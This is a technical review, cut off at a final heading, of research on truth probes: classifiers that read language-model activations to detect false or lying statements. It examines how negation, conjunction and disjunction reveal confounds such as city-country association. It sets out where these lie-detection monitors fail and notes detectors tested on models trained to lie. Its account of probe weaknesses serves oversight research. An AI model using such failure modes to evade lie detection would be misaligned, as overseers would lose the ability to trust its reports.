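# Negation, conjunction and other logical forms in the training of truth probes

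## What a truth probe learns from statements of one form

A truth probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal activity to predict whether the statement the model is processing is true or false. Researchers build these probes because a model's written answers don't reliably reflect the information inside it, since the same model can answer correctly in one context and falsely in another. If true and false statements produce consistently different internal activity, a probe could detect the difference whatever the model writes, which would make it a kind of lie detector.

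It is hard to know whether a probe has learned to detect truth or something that usually accompanies it. Azaria and Mitchell trained an early probe, published in 2023, only on plain affirmative statements. In such statements, several other properties correlate with truth, and inserting "not" breaks this correlation. Levinstein and Herrmann tested the probe on negated statements the same year and it failed. Researchers have argued about the reason since.

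### From a statement to a score

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector, or list of numbers, for every token, and each of these vectors is called an activation. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a freely downloadable model from Meta, has 32 layers, and each of its activations holds 4,096 numbers. Nobody knows in advance what any one of those numbers represents, so training a truth probe means finding a weighting of them that tracks truth. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) traces the method to brain imaging, where researchers train classifiers on scans to decode what a brain represents at a given moment.

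Training a truth probe starts with a set of statements whose truth values are known. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, filled the template "The city of [city] is in [country]" with cities of more than 500,000 inhabitants and wrote one true and one false statement for each. They chose the countries for the false statements in proportion to how often each country appears in the true ones. Otherwise, statements ending in "China" would be true more often than false, and a probe could score well by detecting that word.

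The researcher then gives the model one statement at a time and saves the activation over the last token, usually the full stop. In these models, a token's activation can depend only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's activation can reflect the whole statement. Marks and Tegmark also supported this choice with an experiment. They prompted LLaMA-2-13B to judge the claim that Chicago is in Canada, and replaced activations one at a time with those from a run with "Toronto" instead of "Chicago". Replacing an activation at the end of the statement shifted the model's answer from FALSE towards TRUE, so the answer depends on information carried there.

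Researchers also have to choose which layer to probe. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, picked the one where true and false statements lie furthest apart relative to the spread within each group, which for Llama-3-8B is layer 12. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained a separate probe at every layer because they suspected that the choice affects the conclusions, and they found that it does.

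What remains is to fit the classifier. The usual one is logistic regression, a linear method. Poulis and colleagues subtract the average training activation μ from each activation h, then look for a vector of weights w such that

p(true) = σ(w · (h − μ)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

comes as close as possible to 1 for the true statements and 0 for the false ones. The product w · (h − μ) multiplies each number in the activation by its weight and adds up the results, and σ squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. The weights w define a direction in the space of activations, the truth direction: the further a statement lies along it, the higher its score. The mass-mean probe of Marks and Tegmark skips the fitting and takes w to be the average activation of the true statements minus the average activation of the false ones.

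Finally, the researcher tests the probe on statements that were not used to fit it. Poulis and colleagues trained on 1,116 of their 1,594 city statements and held back the other 478. A good score on the held-back statements shows that the probe has not merely memorised its training sentences, but it rules out little else, because the held-back statements have the same form as the training statements and share all their regularities.

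### AUROC

Most of the scores in this literature are AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) values. AUROC is the chance that a randomly drawn true statement scores higher than a randomly drawn false one, with ties counted as half. Suppose a probe gives two true statements the scores 0.9 and 0.4, and two false statements the scores 0.6 and 0.1. The true statement scores higher in three of the four possible true-false pairs, all except 0.4 and 0.6, so the AUROC is 0.75.

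A value of 1 means that the probe scores every true statement above every false one. Random scores would give 0.5, and a probe at that value has found nothing relevant to truth in the test statements. A value of 0 means that the probe scores every false statement above every true one. It still separates the two groups perfectly, so it has found something that tracks truth exactly, but with the sign reversed.

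AUROC depends only on how a probe ranks statements, not on where it draws the line between "true" and "false". Accuracy, the share of correct verdicts, depends on both, so the two measures can differ greatly. One of Bürger and colleagues' probes misclassified about 200 city statements, all of them false, because its dividing line was in the wrong place, even though its truth direction ranked the same set perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.0.

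Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, tested whether a probe with 4,096 numbers to weight could find a "truth direction" in anything. They replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random ones and trained four kinds of probe on statements about classes of animals. On held-out statements, the probes had AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.58, whereas all four reached 1.0 with the model's real weights. The probes therefore pick up something the model learned in training, but it is still unclear what that is.

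### Truth and its companions

The logical form of a statement is the way it is put together from simple claims. Five forms matter here.

| Logical form | Example |
|---|---|
| Affirmative | Paris is in France. |
| Negated | Paris is not in Japan. |
| Conjoined | It is the case both that Paris is in France and that Dortmund is in Germany. |
| Disjoined | It is the case either that Paris is in France or that it is in Japan. |
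| Question | What country is Paris in? France. |

Affirmative and negated statements each make one claim, and Bao and colleagues call them atomic. An atomic statement's polarity is whether it is affirmative or negated. Questions fit this scheme less well because they have no truth value of their own, so a probe has to classify a question together with an answer. Marks and Tegmark excluded such pairs from their study, reasoning that the pairs aren't true or false. Poulis and colleagues use a different kind of question, placing "Is the following correct?" in front of an ordinary statement.

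Now take two affirmative statements and their negations, and list three properties of each.

| Statement | True | City and country associated | Contains "not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | yes | yes | no |
| Paris is in Japan. | no | no | no |
| Paris is not in France. | no | yes | yes |
| Paris is not in Japan. | yes | no | yes |

A city and a country are "associated" if they belong together, as Paris and France do, whatever the sentence claims about them. The statements in the two affirmative rows are true when the city and country are associated, while those in the two negated rows are true when they are not. Association is therefore a confound, a property that matches truth in the training data but not everywhere, so a probe may learn it instead of truth. If all the training statements are affirmative, a probe can fit them equally well by learning either one.

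A probe that had learned only which cities and countries belong together would give a statement 1 if its city and country match and 0 if they don't. Its AUROC would be 1 on affirmative statements. On negated statements it would be 0, because the false "Paris is not in France" gets 1 and the true "Paris is not in Japan" gets 0. An equal mixture has four pairs of true and false statements to compare. "Paris is in France" scores higher than "Paris is in Japan" and ties with "Paris is not in France", while "Paris is not in Japan" ties with "Paris is in Japan" and scores lower than "Paris is not in France". With each tie counted as half a win, the total is 2 out of 4, an AUROC of 0.5, so someone who looked only at the mixture would conclude that the probe had learned nothing.

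A linear probe cannot classify all four statements correctly by combining the last two columns, association and the word "not". Let association have weight a and "not" have weight n, and suppose the probe classifies a statement as true when its total exceeds a threshold t. "Paris is in Japan" has neither property, so its total is 0 and t must be at least 0. "Paris is in France" requires a to exceed t, and "Paris is not in Japan" requires n to exceed t. But then a + n, the total for "Paris is not in France", also exceeds t, so the probe wrongly classifies that statement as true. A linear probe that gets all four right must use another feature, one in which the model has already combined association with negation. Success on affirmative and negated statements together is therefore more informative than success on either alone.

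Real probes can come very close to the imaginary one. When Poulis and colleagues trained probes on affirmative city statements and tested them on negated ones, the AUROC was about 0 at layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, though the inversion disappeared in the middle layers. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, found a milder inversion in two base models, which are models not yet trained as assistants. Probes trained on simple city statements scored about 0.18 on negated statements in OLMo 2 and 0.16 in Apertus (converted here to AUROC from Laubrock's measure, d′). Probes trained on the negated statements reached 1.0 in both models, so the models' activations did contain information about whether those statements were true. After the first stage of assistant training, the city probes' scores rose to about 0.69 in OLMo 2 and 0.98 in Apertus.

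Laubrock concludes that the direction in the base models encoded whether the city and country belong together, regardless of negation. That is plausible, but an inverted score shows only that the probe follows something opposed to truth on negated statements. It could also be following how probable the text is. Marks and Tegmark found that the correlation between a statement's truth and the log probability LLaMA-2-70B assigns to it was 0.85 for the affirmative city statements and −0.63 for the negated ones. After the words "The city of Paris is not in", the country that the model rates most probable is France. Association and probability therefore lead to nearly the same predictions about the four sentences in the table, and negated statements alone can't be used to distinguish them. Bürger and colleagues describe the inversion using two directions in activation space, one for truth and one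 whose sign depends on polarity, but they don't identify the confound.

### Building statements with "and" and "or"

Conjunctions and disjunctions need more care than negations because their truth values aren't automatically balanced. If two independent claims are each true half the time, only a quarter of the "and" statements are true, and a probe that answered "false" to everything would be right 75% of the time. Marks and Tegmark avoid this by making each claim true with probability 1/√2, so that half the conjunctions are true (1/√2 × 1/√2 = 1/2). They draw the two claims independently, so the truth of the first doesn't help predict the truth of the second. Bürger and colleagues follow the same rule for five further topics, with 500 conjunctions per topic.

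The balance does not protect against a probe that reads just one of the two claims. Consider one that follows the last claim and ignores the first (the calculation is own arithmetic from the sampling rule, not a result from either paper):

- The last claim is false in 29.3% of cases. The conjunction is false too, and the probe is right.
- Both claims are true in 50% of cases, and the probe is right again.
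- The last claim is true and the first false in the remaining 20.7%. The conjunction is false, and the probe is wrong.

That makes 79.3% correct, and the AUROC is also 0.79. A conjunction score should therefore be compared with about 79%, not 50%. A probe that scores 80% may have no access to the first claim, because the score can easily vary by two points either way in a set of 500 statements.

Disjunctions come in two designs. Marks and Tegmark again draw the claims independently, but each is now true with probability 1 − 1/√2, or about 0.293, so that both are false half the time. By the same reasoning, a last-claim probe is right in 79% of cases. Bürger and colleagues use this design only for their set of mixed scientific facts. For the other topics, they name one city and two countries, as in the example about Paris above, and at least one of the countries is always wrong. Half of these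 disjunctions are true, and the correct country comes last in half of the true ones. A last-claim probe therefore gets all the false statements and half of the true ones right, which is 75% of the total (again this report's own calculation). Bao and colleagues reuse these datasets, so both baselines also apply to their results.

Even a score well above the yardstick doesn't rule out that the probe is tracking association rather than truth, because every claim inside these compounds is affirmative. A probe that counted how many of the two claims pair a city with its own country would rank every true conjunction (a count of two) above every false one (zero or one), for an AUROC of 1. It would also rank the disjunctions perfectly. Its accuracy would suffer only if it had to use one threshold for both forms, because a count of one makes an "and" statement false but an "or" statement true.

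A probe's poor score on disjunctions, however, may reflect a limit of the model rather than the probe. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) built statements by the rules of Bürger and colleagues and had seven models judge them, with a neutral instruction to answer "True" or "False". Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was right on 97% of the affirmative statements, 94% of the negated and 93% of the conjoined ones, but on only 53% of the disjunctions. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct was right on 90% of the disjunctions. The smaller model may never work out whether an "or" statement is true, which would leave a probe nothing to find. Its answers alone can't establish this, though, because a model's activations can distinguish true statements from false ones even when its answers don't. OLMo 2 and Apertus, two of the six base models that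 Laubrock studied, judged negated statements poorly, but probes on their activations separated the true ones from the false without error.

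## Levinstein and Herrmann: probes tested on negated statements

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt two of other researchers' recent truth probes in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* and tested them on sentences containing "not". One was Azaria and Mitchell's classifier, which learns from statements labelled true or false. The other was Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which needs no labels and learns from pairs of statements with opposite truth values. The classifier did worse than chance in five of six tests on negated statements, and CCS did barely better than chance.

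### Azaria and Mitchell's classifier

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, argued that a language model could hardly predict text well without some internal record of what is true. For example, "The sun orbits the Earth" may well be followed by a remark that this is an old misconception, while "The Earth orbits the sun" is more likely to be followed by text about the other planets.

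To look for such a record, they put together 6,084 statements about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts, roughly half of them true. For the first five topics, they filled in sentences from tables. The true statement "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" uses the number from hydrogen's row, and the false "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34" uses a number from a different row. For the scientific facts, they asked ChatGPT for well-known facts and then for the opposite of each. The opposites could be affirmative too. For example, the false partner of "The sky is often cloudy when it's going to rain" has "clear" in place of "cloudy". As a result, very few of the statements contain a negation.

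The classifier is a small neural network with three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units and an output between 0 and 1. Unlike the linear probes described above, it is flexible enough to track association and still classify negated statements correctly, by learning to reverse its output when "not" appears. It will learn this only if the training data contain enough negated statements for the reversal to reduce its training error.

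Azaria and Mitchell trained the network on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so that it couldn't succeed by learning facts about one subject. Averaged over topics, it was right on 71% of statements for OPT-6.7b, an older Meta model, and 83% for LLaMA 2 7B, where accuracy ranged from 69% on elements to 92% on cities. When they showed OPT-6.7b a few labelled examples and had it judge the statements itself, it was right only 54% of the time. The network wasn't simply memorising its training data, because it fitted only 62.5% of that data when they shuffled the labels at random, against 86.4% with the real labels.

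All this varies the subject of the statements but hardly their form. Azaria and Mitchell report low scores for two negated sentences, "Jennifer Aniston is not an actress" (0.08) and "Humans don't need water" (0.03). The low scores are correct because both sentences are false, but a classifier that gave a low score to any sentence containing a negation would also have got them right.

### Contrast-Consistent Search

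Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wanted a method that would still work when humans can't supply the right answers. They replaced the labels with the logical constraint that a statement and its negation can't both be true. They thought that few other features in a model would satisfy this constraint.

CCS starts from yes-no questions, such as "Are cats mammals?". It answers each one both ways, which gives a contrast pair: one text ending in "Yes" and one ending in "No". The researcher saves the activation over the last token of each text and then normalises, which means subtracting the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation and the average "No" activation from every "No" activation. The probe turns each normalised activation into a number between 0 and 1. Writing p⁺ for the "Yes" text's number and p⁻ for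 the "No" text's, training looks for the weights that minimise the average over all pairs of

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two numbers add up to 1. On its own, it would allow the useless solution of giving every text 0.5. The second term, the confidence loss, rules this out because it is 0.25 for the pair (0.5, 0.5) but only 0.0001 for (0.99, 0.01). To answer a question, the researcher averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ and treats an average above 0.5 as "Yes".

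The formula doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true", because a probe with all its verdicts reversed meets both conditions equally well. Burns and colleagues suggest that conjunctions could determine this without labels, but in their evaluation they used whichever reading gave the higher accuracy. A CCS probe therefore can't score below 50%, and one that guesses at random will usually score slightly above it.

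The normalisation is meant to prevent another useless solution, in which a probe gives 1 to every text ending in "Yes" and 0 to every text ending in "No". This would satisfy both terms perfectly without tracking truth. Subtracting each group's average activation rules this out for a linear probe. Both groups then have an average activation of zero, so the probe's average score before the final conversion to a value between 0 and 1 is the same for both, and it can't put all of one group above the dividing line and all of the other below.

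Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions. Its accuracy averaged 71.2% across five models, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers (adjusted so that the two possible answers came up equally often) and 83.7% for logistic regression with labels. When the researchers put wrongly answered questions in front of the prompt for UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, the accuracy of its answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed at about 83%. CCS did worst on GPT-J, where it reached 61.7%, compared with 78.1% for logistic regression. GPT-J was the only one of the models that, like LLaMA, reads strictly from left to right and predicts the next token.

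### The classifier on negated statements

Levinstein and Herrmann used LLaMA 30B, a Meta model with 33 billion parameters and 60 layers. They kept Azaria and Mitchell's network design but used activations only from layers 52, 56 and 60, because they expected a model to evaluate a statement's truth after processing its grammar and word meanings. They took the activations at the last word rather than the full stop, after early tests showed little difference between the two. They also added a set of 10,000 statements about capitals. For each topic and layer, they kept the best of ten probes, whereas Azaria and Mitchell had averaged three.

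On affirmative statements about a topic left out of training, the probes did about as well as the originals. The figures are percentages correct.

| Layer | Animals | Capitals | Cities | Companies | Elements | Facts | Inventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (last) | 72.2 | 97.0 | 86.7 | 72.2 | 75.5 | 82.6 | 78.1 |
| 56 | 72.8 | 97.3 | 88.2 | 76.6 | 79.2 | 82.1 | 83.1 |
| 52 | 72.9 | 96.7 | 86.9 | 74.2 | 69.4 | 81.0 | 79.2 |

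The probes' figures for capitals and cities are inflated, because those two sets overlap a good deal and the training data for each included the other.

Levinstein and Herrmann negated some of the statements about scientific facts and 550 of those about companies. For example, "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". They first tested probes trained only on the original sets, excluding the topic being tested. Then they trained new probes on all the original sets, including the affirmative versions of the test statements, plus the negated statements from the other topic.

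| Test statements | Training data | Layer 60 | Layer 56 | Layer 52 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negated facts | original sets only | 40.8 | 37.3 | 37.3 |
| Negated facts | with negated companies | 52.6 | 56.8 | 60.1 |
| Negated companies | original sets only | 55.5 | 46.0 | 43.1 |
| Negated companies | with negated facts | 56.7 | 62.9 | 59.6 |

About half the negated statements are true, so guessing would give 50%. A score of 37% means that the probes picked up something negatively correlated with truth on negated statements, but it is far from full inversion. If "not" had no effect on a probe's output, the probe would be wrong on a negated statement whenever it was right about the affirmative one, and its 82% on facts would become about 18%. The real figures are roughly twice that, so negation did change some of the classifications. Levinstein and Herrmann report accuracy rather than AUROC,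 which makes it hard to tell whether the probes ranked false statements above true ones or the classification threshold was in the wrong place.

Adding negated statements to the training data improved results in all six comparisons, by 1 to 23 percentage points. Levinstein and Herrmann still call the result surprisingly poor, and conclude that the original probes had probably learned a feature that correlates with truth only in the training data. That conclusion follows from the first round of tests alone. The second round is a much weaker test of whether mixed training works, because the 550 negated company statements made up only about 3% of a training set of more than 16,000. A probe could misclassify most of them and still fit the data well. Including the affirmative versions of the test statements may even have hurt, because a probe that has learned to classify "The earth orbits the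 sun" as true may give the same label to a sentence that differs by one word.

Levinstein and Herrmann expected that training on more negated statements would produce better probes. According to Bürger and colleagues, Marks and Tegmark later showed that a linear classifier trained on both affirmative and negated statements about one topic can classify both kinds of statements about other topics.

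### Why pairs of opposites did not save CCS

CCS is trained on both a statement and its negation, which protects it from part of this problem. Association is the same for a statement and its negation, so a probe that tracked it would give both the same score and violate the consistency condition. But Levinstein and Herrmann found that CCS probes trained on their statements and negations were right only 50% to 57% of the time, even though the probes satisfied both conditions almost perfectly.

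Some of these probes were small neural networks with one hidden layer of 100 units. In the last layer of LLaMA 30B, they gave affirmative statements an average score of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04. About half of each group is true, so a good truth probe would average around 0.5 on both. These probes had learned to detect "not". The pattern was the same at layer 56. At layer 52 the averages were 0.39 and 0.60, so the network there satisfied the conditions in some other way, and its accuracy was 50.2%. Subtracting the average activations doesn't stop a network from detecting negation, because it can still use differences in how the numbers in an activation vary together.

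The linear probes failed in another way. In their 2023 paper, Levinstein and Herrmann wrote that CCS probes usually succeeded by detecting negations, but in the later journal version, *Still no lie detector for language models*, they limit this explanation to the neural network probes. They credit Daniel Filan, in a note, with pointing out that the linear probes couldn't separate affirmative from negated statements after normalisation. In *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, a short version they posted online, the linear probes have accuracies of 53% to 56% and losses as low as 0.002. These probes had found directions that met the CCS conditions but had almost nothing to do with truth, and nobody has said what those directions track.

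Such directions are unsurprising, because the loss within each pair is equally low whichever statement gets the 1. For 550 pairs, 2⁵⁵⁰ assignments of ones and zeros satisfy CCS perfectly, and only two of them, the correct one and its exact reverse, sort the statements by truth. A linear probe can't produce all of these patterns, but with thousands of weights it can come close to a great many. CCS works only if the pattern that matches truth is the easiest to find. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes this as an implicit assumption of the method, since normalisation removes the most prominent difference between the two halves of a pair, and the next most prominent may not be knowledge.

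It is unclear how far this counts against CCS as Burns and colleagues used it, because their pairs were mostly longer prompts with two opposite answers at the end, not short sentences with and without "not". Their result for GPT-J had also already suggested that the method struggles with models of LLaMA's type. Levinstein and Herrmann don't report how well a probe with labels would do when trained and tested on the same pairs, so LLaMA 30B's late activations may have held little information about whether the negated statements were true. In that case, no method could have found it.

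### Truth and common belief

Levinstein and Herrmann think probes would face a deeper problem even if they passed every test on negation. To train a probe with labels, a researcher needs statements whose truth is beyond dispute, which excludes claims like "France is hexagonal" or "We are morally responsible for our choices". Nearly all the true statements that remain are also commonly believed, accepted by scientists and easy to check online. A probe that tracked any of these properties would score almost the same as one that tracked truth. Mistakes in the labels would even favour the wrong property. For example, Azaria and Mitchell's scientific facts include the claim that humans have five senses, which most people believe but which isn't clearly true.

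Very little of this argument depends on the negation result, and a probe that handled negation perfectly would not weaken it. A probe that tracked common belief would have passed the negation test, because most people believe that the earth orbits the sun and reject the claim that it doesn't. The failure is evidence that these probes were tracking something else. It also doesn't quite fit the first alternative on Levinstein and Herrmann's list, "true and contains no negation", because a probe of that kind would reject every negated statement and be right about half the time, not 37%. The experiment does provide an example of a probe that scored over 80% on an unseen topic without tracking truth.

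Some of the alternatives to truth are easier to rule out than others. Common belief differs from truth on popular misconceptions, where researchers know the right answer and most people don't. Levinstein and Herrmann also suggest describing an urn with six yellow balls and four purple ones and training a probe to give "The ball drawn is purple" a score of 0.4, which common belief wouldn't help with. "True and verifiable" is much harder to rule out, because researchers can only label statements that someone has been able to verify. Yet people most want a lie detector for claims they can't check themselves, and those are the claims that lack labels. This seems to be the strongest part of the case against supervised probes.

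CCS needs no labels, so this restriction doesn't apply to it. Levinstein and Herrmann reply that logical consistency doesn't single out truth. They point out that, for any property P, the probability that a statement is true and has P, plus the probability that it is false or lacks P, equals 1. This is correct, but it doesn't quite show what they need, because CCS applies the same probe to both statements in a pair. Suppose a claim is true but few people believe it. A probe for "true and commonly believed" gives 0 to the claim and 0 to its negation, which is false. The two add up to 0 instead of 1, so the consistency loss is at its maximum. To avoid this, the probe would have to apply one rule to affirmative statements and a different one to negated statements.

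Their other example, "believed by most people", works better. When most people have taken a side, they believe one statement of the pair and reject the other, so the scores add up to 1 and CCS cannot distinguish majority opinion from truth.

Levinstein and Herrmann also argue that a probe can be accurate without showing what the model believes. They imagine someone who forecasts share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and predicting the opposite. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle, but the uncle doesn't believe them. A probe could likewise extract accurate verdicts from information that the model never uses as a judgement of truth. Following the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, they say that a representation must carry information about a property, be used by the model, and be capable of being wrong. Accuracy on a test set is evidence only for the first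 of these. They leave open whether language models have beliefs, which they regard as a largely empirical question, since keeping track of what is true could well help a model predict text.

### Confusing statements, late layers and later models

Marks and Tegmark describe the statements in both studies as "confusing", which was one of their reasons for building cleaner datasets. Some of the statements are confusing, such as Azaria and Mitchell's true statement "The llama has a diet of herbivore". Negating a statement can make it more confusing. If "sinks" becomes "doesn't sink" in Azaria and Mitchell's false statement "Ice sinks in water due to its higher density", the new sentence could mean that ice floats, which is true, or that ice sinks for some other reason, which is false.

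Confusing statements can't explain the whole result, though, because they pull accuracy towards 50%. The first set of probes scored as low as 37% on negated facts, despite scoring above 80% on the affirmative ones. The objection is stronger against the second round, where scores of 53% to 63% could reflect confusing statements as much as bad probes. Bao and colleagues instead attribute much of the failure to the model.

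Levinstein and Herrmann tested no layer earlier than layer 52 of 60. Readers of the online version also objected, reasonably, that late layers deal mostly with choosing the next token and that the middle of the network would have been a better place to look. Azaria and Mitchell's results, published after Levinstein and Herrmann's test, support this objection. For LLaMA 2 7B, their classifier averaged 83% at the middle layer and 71% at the last.

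The experiment is best read as a result about one model from early 2023, and some later models behave differently. In LLaMA-2-13B, Marks and Tegmark found that city statements and their negations separate in opposite directions in the early layers but in the same direction in later ones. However, the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, both newer than LLaMA 30B, still showed inversion in Laubrock's tests, so a model's date isn't the only factor.

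Azaria and Mitchell's classifier is still in use. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) applies it to reworded statements, and *LUMOS* (2026) uses it to rank the options in multiple-choice questions, after searching for the best layer. *Did you lie*, a later evaluation of lie detectors on models trained to lie, is consistent with the claim in Levinstein and Herrmann's title. It finds existing detectors too weak to support confident claims that a model is lying.

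## Marks and Tegmark: training on statements and their opposites

Levinstein and Herrmann had added only a small share of negated statements to their training data. Marks and Tegmark tried equal numbers of statements and negations. They trained some probes on statements about cities and others on the same statements plus all their negations, then compared how well the two groups classified statements about other subjects. They did the same with comparisons of numbers, where the opposite of "larger than" is "smaller than", which doesn't use the word "not".

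Mixing statements with their opposites improved classification in both cases. Marks and Tegmark also used the probes' directions to change a model's answers, and those results were less consistent. In one model, mixing strengthened the effect for cities but greatly weakened it for numbers.

### Eleven sets of statements

Marks and Tegmark built eight sets of statements meant to be simple, unambiguous and uncontroversial. They took three more sets from other researchers as harder tests.

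| Set | Example | Statements |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine. (true) | 1,496 |
| Negated cities | The city of Sevastopol is not in Ukraine. (false) | 1,496 |
| Larger than | Fifty-eight is larger than sixty-one. (false) | 1,980 |
| Smaller than | Fifty-eight is smaller than sixty-one. (true) | 1,980 |
| Translations | The Spanish word "silla" means "neighbor". (false) | 354 |
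| Negated translations | The Spanish word "nariz" does not mean "giraffe". (true) | 354 |
| City conjunctions | two city statements joined by "and" | 1,500 |
| City disjunctions | two city statements joined by "or" | 1,500 |
| Companies | ArcelorMittal has headquarters in Luxembourg. (true) | 1,200 |
| Common claims | Tomatoes are not actually a vegetable. (true) | 4,450 |
| CounterFact | Olaus Rudbeck spoke the language Swedish. (true) | 31,960 |

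The comparisons use the numbers from fifty-one to ninety-nine, excluding multiples of ten. Both comparison sets contain all 45 × 44 = 1,980 ordered pairs of these 45 numbers, and each pair makes one of its two sentences true and the other false. The range is narrow because LLaMA-13B, Meta's first-generation model, represents the sizes of numbers on an uneven scale, with a much bigger gap between one and ten than between fifty and sixty. Marks, who speaks Spanish, checked the translations by hand and deleted words with more than one good translation.

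Marks and Tegmark used the 7, 13 and 70 billion parameter versions of LLaMA 2. For each model, they trained logistic regression and mass-mean probes on four sets of statements: cities, cities plus negated cities, "larger than", and "larger than" plus "smaller than". They trained CCS probes only on the two mixed sets, since CCS needs pairs of opposites. Each probe was trained on a random 80% of its training set. They used conjunctions and disjunctions only for testing, so this comparison shows how training on opposites affects performance on compound statements, but not the effect of training on compound statements themselves.

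### The mass-mean probe

The mass-mean probe's direction is the difference between the average activations of the true and the false training statements,

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻.

The probe scores an activation x as σ(θ · x), the same form used in logistic regression. But logistic regression fits its weights to best separate the training statements, and those weights can point in a different direction from θ.

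Suppose each activation has only two numbers. Truth puts the activation at (1, 0), falsehood puts it at (−1, 0), and an unrelated feature adds c × (1, 1), where c varies from statement to statement. The average difference between true and false statements is (2, 0), which is exactly how truth changes the activation. A probe with this direction still makes mistakes. For example, a false statement with c = 2 has the activation (1, 2), which the probe classifies as true. The weights (1, −1) avoid the mistake because the unrelated feature's two contributions to the score, c and −c, cancel.

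Logistic regression would therefore find a direction near (1, −1). This direction classifies these statements better than the truth direction does, but it is a less accurate description of how the model represents truth, because adding (1, −1) to a false statement's activation changes the unrelated feature as well as truth.

When the test statements come from the same set as the training statements, Marks and Tegmark correct the mass-mean probe for this by using σ(θ · Σ⁻¹x), where the covariance matrix Σ describes how activations vary among the true statements and among the false ones. They prove that if both groups follow normal distributions with the same Σ, logistic regression with unlimited data finds the direction Σ⁻¹θ. For all other test sets they use plain θ, since unrelated features may vary differently there.

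Marks and Tegmark also subtract the mean from the data and fix the dividing line at zero, because they want to compare directions. Someone checking a single statement would have no dataset mean to subtract, so they would have to choose the dividing line another way.

### How opposites cancel

In LLaMA-13B at layer 13, the direction that separated true from false city statements was roughly perpendicular to the direction that separated true from false negations. For "larger than" and "smaller than" the two directions were nearly opposite. These findings come from an earlier version of the paper, in which Marks and Tegmark considered three explanations:

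- The model has no truth direction. It represents things like the sizes of numbers or the association between cities and countries, which go with truth in one dataset and not in another.
- The model represents truth separately for negations, conjunctions, comparisons and so on.
- The model represents truth in general and also represents other features, whose correlation with truth changes between datasets.

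Marks and Tegmark favour the explanation that the model has a general truth direction, along with other features whose correlation with truth changes between datasets. They call this "misalignment from correlational inconsistency". On their page of interactive charts, they suggest that for the city statements this other feature might be the relation "is in the country of".

Let t be the vector by which truth shifts an activation, and f the vector by which association shifts it. Among city statements, the true ones also have the association, so true and false statements differ by t + f. Among negations, the false ones have the association, so the difference is t − f. Marks and Tegmark illustrate this with t = (1, 1) and f = (−1, 1). The differences are then (0, 2) and (2, 0), which are perpendicular even though both contain t.

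Now pool the two sets. They are the same size and half of each is true, so the mass-mean direction of the pooled data is the average of the two differences:

½ [(t + f) + (t − f)] = t.

Averaging over the city statements and their negations cancels out association and leaves truth. Logistic regression doesn't average, so the cancellation isn't exact, but any weight on association that helps with the city statements will hurt with the negations.

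The same vectors can account for the change across layers in LLaMA-2-13B, where the two sets separate along opposite axes in early layers and along the same axis in later ones. Marks and Tegmark plotted the sets at layers 6, 11 and 15 using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the activations vary most, and found that the axes are perpendicular at a stage in between. They suggest that the early layers compute something like close association and that later layers give more prominence to an abstract feature that correlates with truth in both sets.

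If t and f are perpendicular, the cosine of the angle between t + f and t − f is

(|t|² − |f|²) / (|t|² + |f|²),

which is −1 when there is only association, 0 when the two are equally strong, and 1 when there is only truth. So a truth component that grows from nothing past a fixed amount of association would produce the whole rotation. (This formula is a consequence of their account and doesn't appear in the paper.) It also means that mixing can't help at every layer. Where t is close to zero, the average leaves a probe with almost nothing, and Poulis and colleagues later took up the question of layers in detail.

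I would count the rotation as evidence against separate truth features for affirmative and negated statements, if not very strong evidence.

In a space of 5,120 dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost always close to perpendicular. Separate features would therefore explain the perpendicular stage, but not the opposed axes before it or the shared axis after it.

In Marks and Tegmark's charts for LLaMA-13B, the representations of true and false conjunctions separate about four layers later than those of simple statements about cities. They tentatively suggest that the model builds composite claims out of simpler ones.

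### Transfer to other subjects

A probe trained on city statements and their negations can classify both even if the model has no shared truth direction. If the two sets separate along perpendicular directions, the sum of those directions will classify both sets, whatever each direction represents. Transfer to statements unlike the training data is a harder test.

Marks and Tegmark averaged each probe's accuracy over the test sets it had not trained on, and found that training on statements and their opposites raised the average for both cities and numbers. But for cities, most of the gain came from one test set, the negated translations. The average covers only nine or ten sets, so a rise of 50 percentage points on one set would raise the average by about five. Training on negated cities mostly helped the probe with other sentences containing "not", and a model with a separate feature for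 the truth of negated statements would produce the same result.

The number comparisons are more telling because "smaller than" contains no negation and neither comparison set looks much like the other test statements, yet adding "smaller than" to "larger than" still improved transfer. In the 13B and 70B models, logistic regression, mass-mean and CCS probes trained on both comparisons all classified more than 95% of the Spanish translations correctly. A feature specific to comparisons is unlikely to explain this. The models must represent something for both numbers and vocabulary that separates true statements from false ones, as expected from the cancellation argument.

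Transfer also improved with model size. The mass-mean probe did worse than the other two kinds in the 7B model, but about as well in the larger models. Marks and Tegmark think larger models represent more general concepts, while smaller ones rely more on surface features that separate true from false only within a single dataset.

### Features combined with "not"

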